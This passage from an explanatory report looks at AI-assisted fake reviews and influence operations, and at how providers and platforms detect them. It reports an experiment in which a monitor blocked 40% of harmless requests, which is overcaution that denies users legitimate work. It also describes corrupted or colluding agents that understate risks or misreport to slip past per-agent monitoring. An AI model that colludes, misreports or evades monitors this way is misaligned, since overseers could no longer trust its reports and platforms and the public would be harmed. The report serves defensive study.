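IntegrityGuard, the researchers' own monitor, stopped the most attacks overall, but it also blocked 40% of harmless requests in the collusion tests and used about 50% more tokens than the system without a defence. It did worse than LlamaFirewall when a single corrupted agent understated a risk, missing 50% of attacks compared with LlamaFirewall's 36%.

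The monitor checks each agent separately. It reads the agent's assigned task, tool results and answer, and blocks the answer if, for instance, it contradicts the tool results. This works against collusion when each colluding agent has to misreport something. It wouldn't help with the restaurant, because each agent is assigned to post a favourable review and does so.

Rahman and colleagues also measured how far the damage spread, by dividing the total change in all the agents' outputs by the change in the corrupted agents' outputs:

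$$\text{amplification} = \frac{H_{\text{global}}}{H_{\text{local}}}$$

Without a defence, this ratio was 3.9 for one corrupted agent and 1.5 for several. It falls because more of the damage counts as local when more agents are corrupted. More attacks succeeded with collusion, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that collusion is less dangerous.

The company running such a system can read every agent's records, so it has a much easier task than a provider facing strangers with separate accounts. The experiment also used simulated tools and an older small model, GPT-4o mini, and didn't include attackers who adapt to the defence.

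### Work that no single provider sees

The dating studio used models from different companies for separate jobs. Claude held the conversations, a smaller model suggested replies for the hired workers, and a third edited profile pictures. Even with perfect monitoring, each provider would have seen only part of the scam.

Sometimes the provider's model plays only a very small part in an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank that used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts and logos. The articles on its website came from elsewhere, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI sampled were copies of other people's work. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports on another Russian front, a research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know who they were working for. Much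 of what it published was the staff's original research, which software that detects AI-generated text would not have flagged. OpenAI exposed this operation in October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

A refusal can also lead a user to continue the work where the provider can't see it. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report showing that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports described thousands of fake accounts and open-weight models run on local computers. OpenAI learned of this only because the user returned to ChatGPT for help with these reports.

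Companies can see more of a coordinated operation by sharing what they know. A lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate a Russian-run account used to write for fake African news pages. Meta banned the pages and OpenAI banned the account. Outside researchers can also help, as when a tip from investigators at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operation that ran its propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic.

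In the restaurant example, the review site could send the suspicious texts to several AI providers and ask whether they had generated them. If four providers each found 50 matches, together they would account for all 200 texts. But each provider would need to have kept the text, and a search for exact matches would miss texts whose wording had been changed slightly. If the texts came from an open-weight model, there would be no provider to ask. Sharing also makes mistakes more harmful, because a wrongly accused user could lose access to several services at once. Providers should share the evidence and let each company check it before acting.

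### What the affected platform can do

Platforms catch some coordinated accounts on their own. In the tech and tariffs case, X appears to have suspended all the accounts that quoted the same post, independently of OpenAI's investigation. The user behind the Takaichi campaign reported that platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The same user recorded over 50,000 posts by one unit on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, about 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments, although OpenAI couldn't verify the figures.

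These cases show that platforms can recognise groups of fake accounts, but not that they can tell whether an agent or a person is operating one. ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, but an offender can use software that doesn't. The distinction isn't very useful for fake reviews anyway, because two hundred invented reviews do the same damage if a person types them, and an honest diner may let an agent post a real one.

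Offenders also prepare for platforms' checks. The Malaysian operation made its accounts behave normally for a while before using them. The dating studio made its apps behave differently during app-store reviews, and it varied the code across more than 20 apps so that the stores wouldn't connect them.

Coordinated accounts can also abuse a platform's own reporting system. The Chinese user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account but couldn't establish why. A platform that automatically hides posts after a certain number of complaints lets whoever has the most accounts decide what gets hidden. It would be safer to give more weight to complaints from people whose earlier ones proved accurate, and to have a person review a sudden wave of reports before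 restricting anyone.

The review site can ask for evidence that costs money to fake. If each reviewer needs a receipt for a £15 meal, 200 reviews require £3,000 of meals or 200 convincing forgeries. The restaurant owner can issue false receipts, so confirmation from a separate booking or payment company would be stronger evidence. Requiring that confirmation would exclude honest diners who walked in and paid cash. The site could still publish their reviews, but base the star rating only on confirmed visits.
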